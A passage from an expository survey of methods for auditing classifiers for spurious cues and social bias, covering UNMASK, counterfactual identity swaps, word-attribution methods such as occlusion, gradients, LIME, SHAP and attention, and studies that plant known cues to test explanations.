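All these tests require someone to suspect a cue in advance. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK, the system that produced the BERT and RoBERTa results described earlier, automates both the search for cues and the testing.

The system first gives a language model, GPT-4o, small batches of training examples without their labels. GPT-4o proposes patterns that recur in the examples but should not matter for the task, and writes each one as a line of code that is either true or false of any input. For pairs of sentences, one line is true if the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never". Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description. From 5,000 sentence pairs, GPT-4o produced 625 proposals, and 172 remained after the system discarded faulty ones and duplicates.

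Each cue is a piece of code, so the system can run it on every example and count how often the cue occurs with each label. It keeps a cue only if the odds of some label are at least 1.5 times as high with the cue as without it. The association must also be statistically significant after correcting for the number of cues tested, and must hold in a set of examples set aside to check it. The system then selects the ten cues that score best on a combination of strength, frequency and precision.

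At this point the method has only found correlations in the data. A quick screen checks whether the classifier predicts the label associated with a cue too often on examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label. GPT-4o then edits examples to remove the cue while keeping the correct label the same. The code checks that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without seeing the original label. If an edit fails either check, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.

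In one pair, the first sentence said that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may be built in the pagoda style. The second said that neither could be, "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed the ending to "because this construction style is unknown" and replaced "neither" with "cannot". The sentences still contradict each other but no longer contain the words that UNMASK had singled out.

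For each edited example, the system measures the change in the probability of the label $y$ that goes with the cue:

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x_{\text{original}}).$$

It counts the cue as used if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test comparing each example with its edited copy gives a p-value below 0.01.

Editing the sentence pairs confirmed that BERT uses nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa uses six. Removing words that the two sentences share had the largest effect on BERT, lowering the probability it gave to "the second sentence follows from the first" by 15 points. Neither network appeared to use the "always" and "never" cue, but this result is uncertain because the test had only 27 usable examples. BERT's probability still fell by 7.4 points on average, about as much as for some of the confirmed cues, and Ravuru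 and Srivastava calculate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. They lean towards the view that the networks ignore the cue, but the data are also consistent with BERT using it.

The comments in CivilComments bear more directly on bias. Without information about which groups to look for, UNMASK found ten cues that included words for six of the eight annotated identities. The ten words with the highest pointwise mutual information were all insults, and none referred to an annotated identity. All ten of UNMASK's cues passed the test on both networks. For instance, removing words for race or ethnicity lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 48.5 points. That figure is an upper limit because these edits removed several cues at once when a comment contained them, while the earlier edits removed one at a time.

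The two identities UNMASK missed were male and female. None of the ten cues contained words for them, so UNMASK never tested whether the networks relied on those words, and its results are not evidence that the networks ignored them. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about gender bias.

Derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of any cue, 66.8 points on BERT. These words are genuine evidence of toxicity on almost any definition, but GPT-4o proposed them even though it was told to propose only patterns that are not essential to the task. The later stages could not correct this because they test whether classifiers use a cue, not whether they should, so someone still has to read the list of proposed cues.

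When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, UNMASK confirmed none of the five cues it could test in one collection and none of eight in another. All of them were words like "excellent" or "terrible". Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the method works, because such words are genuine evidence of sentiment. BERT may still use these words, since the edits had to preserve each review's sentiment and so left other words that conveyed it. Reviews in one of the collections average 231 words. The same reasoning should apply to "idiot" in toxic comments, yet the effect there was enormous. Perhaps BERT depends more on particular insults than on particular words of praise, or perhaps the edited comments were milder than the originals. A human reviewer judged that 49 of 50 edited comments had kept the correct label, but a comment can become milder and still count as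 toxic.

UNMASK also uses the cues to repair the classifier. It groups training examples by label and by whether a cue is present, takes equal numbers from each group, and retrains BERT's last layer on the balanced set. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier method reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% using hand-labelled groups, so the automatic cues were an adequate substitute.

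It is less clear what the improvement means for bias. The original classifier did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, so the 59.0% reflects abuse that it missed. Treating identity terms as signs of toxicity would cause the opposite error, so it cannot directly explain the missed abuse. The higher figure also does not show that the repaired classifier wrongly flags fewer harmless comments. With a different repair method, UNMASK's cues gave better results than simpler lists of cues on harmless comments about all eight identities, but worse results on toxic comments about all eight.

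### An agent that tests image classifiers

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that automates the same kind of search for image classifiers. The agent is a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that can query the classifier, generate and edit images, and write code to combine these steps. It proposes a feature that the classifier might rely on, makes images to test the idea, and revises the idea based on the scores.

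When the agent reaches a conclusion, it has to check it by generating one set of pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and another that should score low. In one run, it had concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears best in educational settings. Among the new pictures, bears that a child was playing with scored highest, so the agent started another round of experiments. Most runs end after two to four rounds.

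To test how often the agent is right, the researchers built 130 classifiers that rely on known cues. Each combines an object detector with a second model that lowers the score when the cue is absent. For example, one bird detector responds fully only to birds on a beach. The agent's descriptions predicted the classifiers' behaviour better than those of a similar agent that did not check its conclusions. When GPT-4 compared the two agents' descriptions with the true cue, it chose the self-checking agent's about 60% of the time where the cue was strong (50% would mean no preference).

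Some of the planted cues were demographic, and the agent did worse when these went against stereotypes, as with an apron detector that responded more to aprons on men. Li and colleagues think this is probably because the language model's expectations limit which ideas it tries. If so, an automated audit could miss biases that nobody expects. The agent also had trouble when a classifier had two cues and either was enough. It found both in only one out of five such cases, probably because it stopped after finding one, compared with four out of five cases where the classifier needed both at once.

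The agent also examined models in general use. It reported that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, recognises teachers by their classrooms, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Relying on crosswalks is dangerous because a car must also detect pedestrians who cross elsewhere. Whether a classroom is legitimate evidence that someone is a teacher depends on the task, and the researchers leave that judgement to the user.

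### Edits that change more than the cue

The test assumes that the swap changes nothing else of importance, but sometimes it changes the correct answer. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", which people use as an insult, and "That's so straight", which they do not. A classifier is right to score these differently, and forcing it to score them equally could harm the group that the insult targets. Garg and colleagues therefore concentrate on comments that annotators had labelled harmless, where they expect this problem to be rarer. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) and *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) instead compare how likely a sentence is with each group's name in it, and exclude swaps where one group could not plausibly replace the other.

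Other swaps don't change the label but make the sentence false or odd. For example, if "Christians go to church" becomes "Jews go to church" and the score changes, the odd combination may be the cause. A sensible counterpart, such as "Jews go to temple", requires changing two words. Longer texts often contain several words linked to a group, but according to *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022), researchers had mostly tried their methods on short texts or texts with only one such word.

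Dialect and topic are even harder to change, because neither depends on a single word. To turn a tweet in African American English into standard English, a tester may have to change most of it, and the tone may change too. A tester also can't change a tweet's topic from football to cooking without changing other things about it. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that a line of code that returns true or false for a text cannot capture topic or style, so UNMASK never proposes them as cues and largely misses two of the main sources of bias in training data.

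Another objection to swapping race, which Garg and colleagues cite, is that race is a social construction, bound up with so much else in a person's life that it makes little sense to imagine changing it alone. They reply that they change words in a text, not anyone's identity. The reply is fair, but it limits what the test can show. A classifier might give a post the same score whether it contains "black" or "white" and still treat black authors worse because of how they write.

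Some texts, such as a biography that mentions a women's college, have no plausible counterpart of the other gender. For these, *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) describes a method that changes the network's numerical representation of the text instead of its words. The method finds the part of the representation from which a linear model could predict gender and replaces it with the value typical of a man's biography, given everything else in the representation. The classifier then receives the altered representation. Any information about gender that a linear model cannot detect remains. People also cannot read the altered representation, so they cannot check that only the gender has changed, as they could with an edited sentence.

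## Scoring each word's contribution to a decision

A swap test covers only the cues someone thinks to swap. Attribution methods score every word's contribution to the output, so they could draw attention to a cue nobody suspected. The methods often disagree about the same text because they define "contribution" differently. In the formulas below, $f_c(x)$ is the probability the classifier gives label $c$ for text $x$, and $a_i$ is the score of the $i$-th word.

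### Deleting a word

Occlusion removes one word, or covers it with a neutral filler, and measures how far the probability falls:

$$a_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$. The invented classifier gives "My Muslim neighbour brought us soup" a toxicity score of 0.62. Suppose the score is 0.18 without "Muslim" and 0.60 without "soup". Then "Muslim" gets 0.62 − 0.18 = 0.44 and "soup" gets 0.02. Without the identity term, the post would have stayed up.

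Swapping "Muslim" for the other two groups gave an individual unfairness of 0.37, so both tests indicate bias here. But the results can differ, because deletion compares the post with one that mentions no group, while swapping compares it with posts about other groups. "My Christian neighbour brought us soup" scores 0.20, and deleting "Christian" lowers the score to 0.18, so the occlusion score is only 0.02. Individual unfairness is 0.26, because the Muslim and Jewish versions score higher. If the classifier penalises all three groups equally, occlusion gives each identity term a high score, but swapping does not detect the penalty. Deletion is therefore the better test for a penalty on any mention of religion, and swapping is better for finding differences in how the classifier treats religions.

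Each test also has side effects. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) points out that swapping one name for another can change how common, long and unusually spelled the name is. Deleting the word avoids having to choose a replacement but often leaves an ungrammatical sentence. The classifier's training data did not include such sentences, so its output may change because the text is odd rather than because the word is missing.

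Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, use a language model to fill the gaps left by removed words with likely phrases, which avoids broken sentences. They then score each word's necessity, the proportion of cases in which replacing the word changes the prediction, and its sufficiency, the proportion in which the prediction stays the same when the word is kept and other words change. For a good classifier, "women" in "I hate women" should have fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, and low sufficiency, because mentioning women is not hateful.

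An occlusion score is closer to a measure of necessity, so a high score for "women" is a sign of bias in a friendly sentence but not in a hateful one. Balkır and colleagues trained the gap-filling model only on harmless posts because it might otherwise generate hateful text around the word "women", which the classifier would be right to flag.

### Following the gradient

A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 768 numbers in the standard version of BERT. The gradient measures how fast the output would change if one of these numbers changed slightly. For the $k$-th number $u_{ik}$ of word $i$, it is

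$$g_{ik} = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial u_{ik}}.$$

Gradients are faster to compute than occlusion because one pass back through the network produces them for the whole text, while occlusion runs the network again for every word. On the language model Qwen3-4B, Wang and colleagues measured 0.24 seconds per comment for gradients and 4.2 seconds for occlusion.

A variant multiplies each number by its gradient, giving $u_{ik}\,g_{ik}$. In a linear model, this product is exactly what the feature adds to the score, like the term for "henry" in the newsgroup classifier. In a neural network, the product only approximates this contribution, because the gradient describes the effect of small changes and removing a word is a large change.

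Either way, each word now has hundreds of scores $s_{ik}$, one for each of the $d$ numbers in its embedding. Researchers usually combine them by taking the mean or the L2 norm:

$$a_i^{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} s_{ik}, \qquad a_i^{\text{L2}} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{d} s_{ik}^2}.$$

The mean of a word's scores shows whether the word counts for or against the label, but opposite effects cancel out. If an embedding had only two numbers, with scores of 0.3 and −0.3, the mean would be 0. The L2 norm would be 0.42, since it measures how strongly the output responds to the word, regardless of direction.

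Gradients can also miss a feature that has already had its full effect. Imagine an output that rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. When the feature is 2, the gradient is zero, even though the feature produced the entire output. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $b$, such as the embedding of a blank filler, to the actual input $u$:

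$$a_{ik} = (u_{ik} - b_{ik}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(b + \alpha(u - b)\big)}{\partial u_{ik}}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full output. The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. A program approximates the integral by adding up gradients at a series of points. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) uses between 50 and 100 points. The result depends on the baseline, and it isn't obvious what a neutral text would be.

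The related methods DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation also work backwards through the network but replace some of the ordinary gradients with their own rules, as *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) explains. Layer-wise relevance propagation produced the heatmaps of the horse photographs.

*From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a model that predicts the outcome of court cases from a text embedding of 768 numbers and single facts such as the number of prior cases. Raw scores for these inputs are hard to compare because a score's size depends on how many numbers the input contains, so the study also reports standardised scores. To compare the influence of race with that of prior cases, it replaces each value with every other value in the data and measures the change in the prediction.

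### LIME and SHAP

LIME needs only the classifier's outputs. It makes many copies of the text with random words removed, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results:

$$f_c(x_z) \approx w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if copy $x_z$ contains word $i$ and 0 if not, and $n$ is the number of words. Copies that are closer to the original count for more in the fit. The weight $w_i$ is the word's score. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* used 50 copies per text, the default in a common software library. With so few copies, a long text can get noticeably different scores if LIME runs again.

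SHAP uses the Shapley value, which economists devised to divide a payment fairly among people who earned it together. It starts from an empty text, adds the words one at a time and records how much each addition changes the output. A word's score is its average change over all possible orders:

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[f_c(S \cup \{i\}) - f_c(S)\Big],$$

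where $N$ is the set of all $n$ words and $S$ is the set already added.

Averaging over orders helps when either of two words is enough to raise the score. Suppose a post contains "Muslim" and "mosque", and its toxicity score is 0.6 with either word or both but 0.2 with neither. Deleting one word changes nothing, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. With SHAP, whichever word is added first raises the output by 0.4, and the other adds nothing. Each word is first in half of the orders, so both get 0.2.

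A text of 20 words has more than a million subsets, so in practice SHAP estimates the scores from a sample of them. Most subsets are strings of disconnected words, which makes the problem with unnatural inputs worse than for occlusion.

### Attention

Networks such as BERT contain a mechanism called attention, which determines how much each word's representation draws on every other word. The network computes two lists of numbers for each word, a query and a key, and compares every query with every key:

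$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

The queries are the rows of $Q$, the keys are the rows of $K$, and $d$ is now the length of a key. The softmax function turns each row of the result into positive weights that add up to 1. Each layer of a network has several such tables of weights. The simplest way to score a word is to add up the weight it receives across all the tables in all the layers, and *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations* uses a sum of this kind. Two more elaborate versions, attention rollout and attention flow, trace the weights from layer to layer.

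The network computes these weights anyway, so using them takes almost no extra computation. But, as with the biographies, a large weight does not prove that a word affected the prediction, or show the direction of any effect. *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (2022) summarises the dispute over whether attention explains anything. Serrano and Smith, and Jain and Wallace, found that the weights in a single layer correspond only weakly and inconsistently to a word's importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that a layer cannot be judged separately from the rest of the model.

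### Preferences that come from the method

A high score can also come from the attribution method. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences with random labels. One dataset contained only sequences of 20 symbols, each a full stop or a comma. There was nothing to learn, so over many sequences an unbiased method should rank each of the 20 positions as most important equally often.

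The researchers measured the distance from this even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. On the full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Integrated gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16 respectively. Some of the unevenness may come from the networks, which can respond to position even when it is useless, but that cannot explain why the two methods differ so much on the same network.

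In a second experiment, the networks learned almost perfectly to recognise statements about cause and effect, and the preferences were mild. BERT's scores leaned slightly towards the last of three sentences. An identity term at the top of one post's list is therefore weak evidence of bias, especially if the classifier is poor. In both experiments, the method that differed most from the others was usually the most biased, so comparing several methods gives some protection.

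### Using the scores to detect bias

Wang and colleagues turned word scores into a bias check by looking only at words that indicate a group. They call the largest of these scores the sensitive token reliance, a token being a word or part of one:

$$R(x) = a_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \underset{j \in T}{\arg\max}\; |a_j|,$$

where $T$ is the set of identity terms in the post. The formula picks the score with the largest absolute value and keeps its sign, so scores of 0.10 and −0.25 give a reliance of −0.25. In the post about soup, "Muslim" is the only identity term, and reliance measured by occlusion is 0.44. Using the sum or the average of the scores gave similar results.

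The researchers tested whether predictions with high reliance also had high individual unfairness. They used comments about the same groups as in their swap test, leaving out those with slurs, which can be genuine evidence of toxicity. One set of comments came from CivilComments and the other from a competition that Jigsaw ran in 2019. Despite its name, the second set comes from the same platform as CivilComments, not from the Wikipedia data described earlier, so similar results on both sets are not independent confirmation.

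They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for the task and asked three language models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, whether each comment was toxic. They then compared 16 variants of 11 attribution methods, including KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores, but not LIME. For each variant, they calculated the correlation between reliance and individual unfairness separately for each group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute values. An average of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

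The table shows most of the results for race on CivilComments. DecompX traces each word's share of the internal representations through the network. The last column shows comprehensiveness, a common measure of faithfulness. It is the average drop in probability when the tester hides the highest-scoring words.

| Method | Correlation, BERT | Correlation, Qwen3-4B | Comprehensiveness, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
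| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.2 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.5 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 4.8 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.8 |
| Gradient × input, L2 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 4.9 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 | 10.7 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | not tested | 16.1 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 | 7.4 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 6.0 |
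| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.8 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that occlusion and the L2 methods detect biased predictions effectively. That conclusion is reasonable for BERT, although a correlation of 0.66 accounts for less than half of the variation in unfairness. For Qwen3-4B, the best correlation is 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth.

The scores may still be useful for deciding which predictions to check. When the researchers split Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions in half by the L2 norm of the gradient, average unfairness was 5.02 percentage points in the upper half and 0.09 in the lower half. Asking language models to judge whether predictions were biased gave a much less clear separation. Part of this gap may reflect confidence rather than bias. When a model is almost certain of its answer, its probability barely responds to any change in the text, so the gradient and the individual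 unfairness are both likely to be small. Applying the same split to the scores of neutral words would show how much of the effect is specific to identity terms.

Occlusion probably does well because it resembles the swap test: both change the identity term and observe the output. The L2 norm has an advantage because it measures only the size of a word's effect, and individual unfairness counts a rise and a fall of the same size equally. The mean must also get the direction right, which Wang and colleagues think is why it does badly. Positive and negative values cancelling out across hundreds of numbers would also make it do badly.

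Another comparison gives only weak support for the L2 norm. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* translated sentences and checked whether matching words got similar scores in both languages. For gradient times input on a multilingual BERT, the correlation between languages was 0.71 with the L2 norm and 0.06 with the mean. But the L2 norm of the word's embedding alone, which does not depend on the prediction, reached 0.70. A method can therefore do well on this test without explaining anything about the classifier's decision.

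### Why the most faithful method was not the best detector

The most faithful method is not necessarily the best one for a bias check. Across all the methods, Wang and colleagues found no clear link between comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, and correlation with unfairness. DecompX had the highest comprehensiveness for BERT but only a middling correlation, while the absolute value of occlusion had nearly the lowest comprehensiveness and the highest correlation.

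They give two reasons. First, faithfulness measures assess the scores of all the words, but the bias check uses only the identity terms, so a method can score most words in a comment correctly but get "black" wrong. Second, faithfulness tests hide words, whereas individual unfairness is measured by swapping them, and the two can give different results, as the post about a Christian neighbour showed.

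The measure also penalizes methods that ignore whether a word raises or lowers the toxicity score. These methods rank words by absolute value, so words that strongly lower the score appear at the top of the list beside words that raise it. Hiding both kinds at once leaves the probability roughly unchanged, so the method seems unfaithful even if it has identified the words that matter.

Comprehensiveness may also be too crude to rank methods. In the multilingual study, its standard deviation across all the methods was only 0.01, and the researchers concluded that noise from the unnatural inputs hid the differences. Kamp and colleagues found that it failed to detect the plain gradient's strong bias toward certain positions. Their networks had learned nothing, so hiding any symbol left the probability unchanged.

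A small study with people also suggested that explanations can be easy to read without helping people detect bias. Wang and colleagues showed six annotators 48 comments about race that the models had classified correctly, with word scores from several methods, and asked how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The annotators' ratings correlated with individual unfairness at 0.43 when they saw absolute occlusion scores and 0.40 when they saw attention. The correlation was only 0.12 for the L2 norm of gradient times input, which the annotators had rated the easiest method to interpret.

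### Choosing the fairest model

A developer with several versions of a classifier might pick the one with the lowest average reliance on identity terms. Wang and colleagues tried this with seven versions of BERT and four of Qwen3-4B, most of them adjusted to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by average absolute reliance on identity terms, measured over 200 to 500 comments, and compared this ranking with the ranking by individual unfairness on the test comments.

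Some methods did well in particular cases, such as the L2 norm of the gradient for race and religion in BERT, and occlusion for gender and religion in Qwen3-4B. None consistently matched the swap-test ranking described earlier. Swapping also often took less computation, since a swap between two groups requires only one extra run of the model per comment.

The researchers suggest that adjusting a model to reduce bias also changes how the attribution method scores it. A score of 0.3 might then be unusually high in one version and ordinary in another, so the scores can identify a model's most biased predictions but can't show which of two models is more biased. For occlusion, the reason may be more specific. Training a classifier on copies of each post with the groups swapped teaches it to treat the groups alike, but it may still penalise any mention of a group. Individual unfairness would then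 fall while the occlusion scores stayed high.

A developer who can make sensible swaps of identity terms could also measure individual unfairness directly within a single model. Word scores are more useful where a swap is difficult, as with "Christians go to church", because they require a list of identity terms but no matching replacements. They are also more useful for finding cues that nobody has listed, although the correlation with individual unfairness does not test this use.

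### What the scores pick up in gender stereotypes

Two studies looked at all the high-scoring words instead of a fixed list. In both, the classifier decided whether a text expressed a gender stereotype, so a word like "women" could be genuine evidence.

In *An Explainable Approach to Understanding Gender Stereotype Text*, Jeyaraj and Delany (2024) trained BERT on three collections of texts and examined the three highest-scoring words in each text. Adjectives and verbs were over-represented among them. For "She liked to bake cookies and pies all day", which the classifier correctly labelled a stereotype, the top words were "she", "liked" and "bake". The classifier also gave that label to "She is outside doing yard work", which goes against the stereotype. The researchers think the classifier had not learned that the same activity can be stereotypical for one gender but not the other.

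The score combines two methods by dividing each word's attention by its SHAP value, which is questionable. A word that hardly affected the output has a SHAP value near zero and can therefore get an enormous score, while a large SHAP value lowers a word's score. This formula may partly explain the prominence of adjectives and verbs.

Jeyaraj and Delany (2025), in *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, compared the words selected by LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and attention with those selected by people. Three annotators highlighted the words that made each text a stereotype, and the researchers kept the words that at least two had highlighted. They measured overlap by dividing the number of words that both a method and the annotators selected by the number that either selected. The overlap was 32% for LIME and between 36% and 38%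 for the other three methods. It was higher on hate speech, between 44% and 65%, probably because insults are easy to spot.

More than 95% of the words that each method selected did not refer explicitly to gender, and pronouns such as "she" were rarely among them. This does not show that the classifier ignored pronouns, because the researchers had discarded the scores of stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of"), and standard stopword lists include "he", "she" and "her". Discarding stopwords in an audit for gender bias could remove the most obvious evidence.

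SHAP, integrated gradients and attention agreed with one another on at least 93% of the words, while LIME agreed with them on only about 66%. Jeyaraj and Delany suggest that LIME differs because it explains individual predictions, but the other three methods also score the words of individual texts. LIME selected fewer words per text, which could account for much of the difference. If the other methods select most of the words in a short text, they are bound to agree. LIME also found the most explicitly gendered words, so it may be worth consulting when gender is the concern, even though Kamp and colleagues found that methods that disagree with the others tend to be the most biased.

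Agreement with annotators also does not show that a method is faithful, because a faithful method would have disagreed with them if the classifier had relied on a spurious cue.

### Bias spread over many words

All these methods work best when the bias comes from a few words. A woman's biography might contain 20 words that are each slightly more common in women's biographies, such as the name of a college, a sport or a charity. If each lowers the probability of "surgeon" by 0.02, together they lower it by 0.40, easily enough to change the prediction, but each score is small enough to be mistaken for noise. Sensitive token reliance would be zero, because none of the words is an identity term.

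Wang and colleagues tested an incomplete list. They measured reliance using only "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her", but measured unfairness by swapping all 222 words on their list for each gender. The correlations barely changed. This suggests that leaving out a word like "waitress" matters little, but the omitted words all referred directly to men or women, so the test provides little evidence about indirect clues to gender, such as colleges or sports.

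A developer can add up integrated gradients or SHAP scores over a group of words, or use occlusion to remove the whole group at once. Either approach would reveal the 0.40 in the example if the developer knew which 20 words to include.

*Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations* proposes a way to find proxies, words that indirectly reveal a group. In its example, developers had trained a classifier not to rely on "Muslim", but it still labelled "people who bomb are not always the follower of quran" as hate speech, with much of its attention on "quran". The method trains a second network to predict the group from the same texts. It then measures how much the words that receive the most attention in each network overlap, repeating this for different numbers of top words. A large overlap suggests that the classifier relies on words that reveal the group.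 De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for proxies in biographies in a similar way.

The method needs texts with known group membership, and the doubts about attention also apply to it. It also cannot distinguish a proxy from genuine evidence that is more common in one group. In a biography, "midwifery" would help one network predict that the person is a woman and the other predict that she is a nurse. The method would count the word as bias because both networks use it, although it is directly relevant to her occupation.

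## Whether explanations expose a bias that is known to be there

An auditor usually can't check whether an attribution method is right to give "midwifery" a high score, because nobody knows which cues an ordinary classifier relies on. Researchers avoid this problem by creating the bias themselves. They plant a cue that correlates with one label in the training data, train a classifier, and confirm that it uses the cue. Then they test whether an explanation shows the cue, or whether a person reading the explanation notices it. They need to confirm that the classifier uses the cue because classifiers ignore some cues that correlate strongly with the label, and an explanation that left out an unused cue would be correct.

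### Wolves and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, the inventors of LIME, ran the best-known test of this kind in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

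The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one advanced course in machine learning. The classifier was right on eight and misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

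The result is encouraging, but the study was small and its design made the task fairly easy. Even without explanations, both mistakes suggested that the classifier relied on snow, and the students knew about spurious correlations. There was no control group that answered the questions twice without seeing explanations, so part of the change may have come from looking at the predictions again. The students also never judged a classifier that relied on genuine evidence, and they might have come to distrust that too.

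In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues compared two classifiers trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. For one classifier, they first removed many words that would be useless outside the newsgroups, such as authors' names. The classifier trained on the original posts was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). People recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning, compared explanations from both classifiers for a few posts. Most picked the one that did better on the web pages, although it was less accurate on the held-out posts. But the misleading cues were visible words, and an auditor rarely has a cleaner version of the same classifier for comparison.

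### Cues that the auditor knows about and cues that nobody suspects

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what the cue might be. Its example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

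They used three tasks: sorting hand X-rays by stage of development, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task they added a cue to the training pictures of one class. The cue was a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To measure whether a network relied on cue $c$ for class $j$, they took pictures that the network did not assign to $j$, added the cue, and counted how often the prediction changed to $j$. They call the result the spurious score:

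$$\text{SC}_{c,j} = P\big(f(x+c)=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted class and $x+c$ is the picture with the cue added. If the tag changed the prediction to "pre-puberty" for 90 out of 100 hand X-rays, the score would be 0.9. The researchers called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class. Their results therefore concern almost total reliance. A classifier that gives a pronoun only a little weight would probably be harder to catch.

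They then compared explanations from the two kinds of network in three ways:

- The known-cue measure takes a picture that contains the cue and compares the spurious network's explanation with an ideal one that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- The unknown-cue measure takes a picture without the cue and compares the spurious network's explanation with the normal network's. A high value is bad, because an engineer who has only such pictures would notice nothing wrong.
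- The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison on a picture that contains the cue. A high value is bad here too, because the explanation may blame a cue that the normal network ignores.

The first explanations they tested were heatmaps from four gradient-based methods. They measured the similarity between two heatmaps with an index on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.75 is high. The table shows results on hand X-rays for the plain gradient and for guided backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive values back through the network.

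| Measure | Tag, gradient | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, gradient | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The heatmaps did not expose reliance on the blur, even when the researchers looked for it. They marked the tag when it was in the picture, even if the network was not using it. On the dog pictures, the gradient heatmaps of networks that relied on the tag matched the ideal explanation at 0.71, while those of normal networks matched it at 0.76. A bright tag in one of these heatmaps was therefore not evidence that the network relied on it.

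The results for unknown cues are harder to interpret. A similarity of 0.37 is weak, so the two networks' gradient heatmaps did differ on pictures without the tag. But two normal networks might differ just as much. The difference is also of little use to the engineer in the example, because she has no normal network to compare hers with.

The second family of methods, concept activation, measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. The researchers tested one such method, TCAV. It detected the tag and the stripes when they specified those concepts, but it did not detect the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When they tested only medical concepts, such as particular bones of the hand, the spurious network's results did not differ significantly from the normal network's. They also tried a method that finds concepts automatically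 by cutting pictures into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and failed on stripes and blur.

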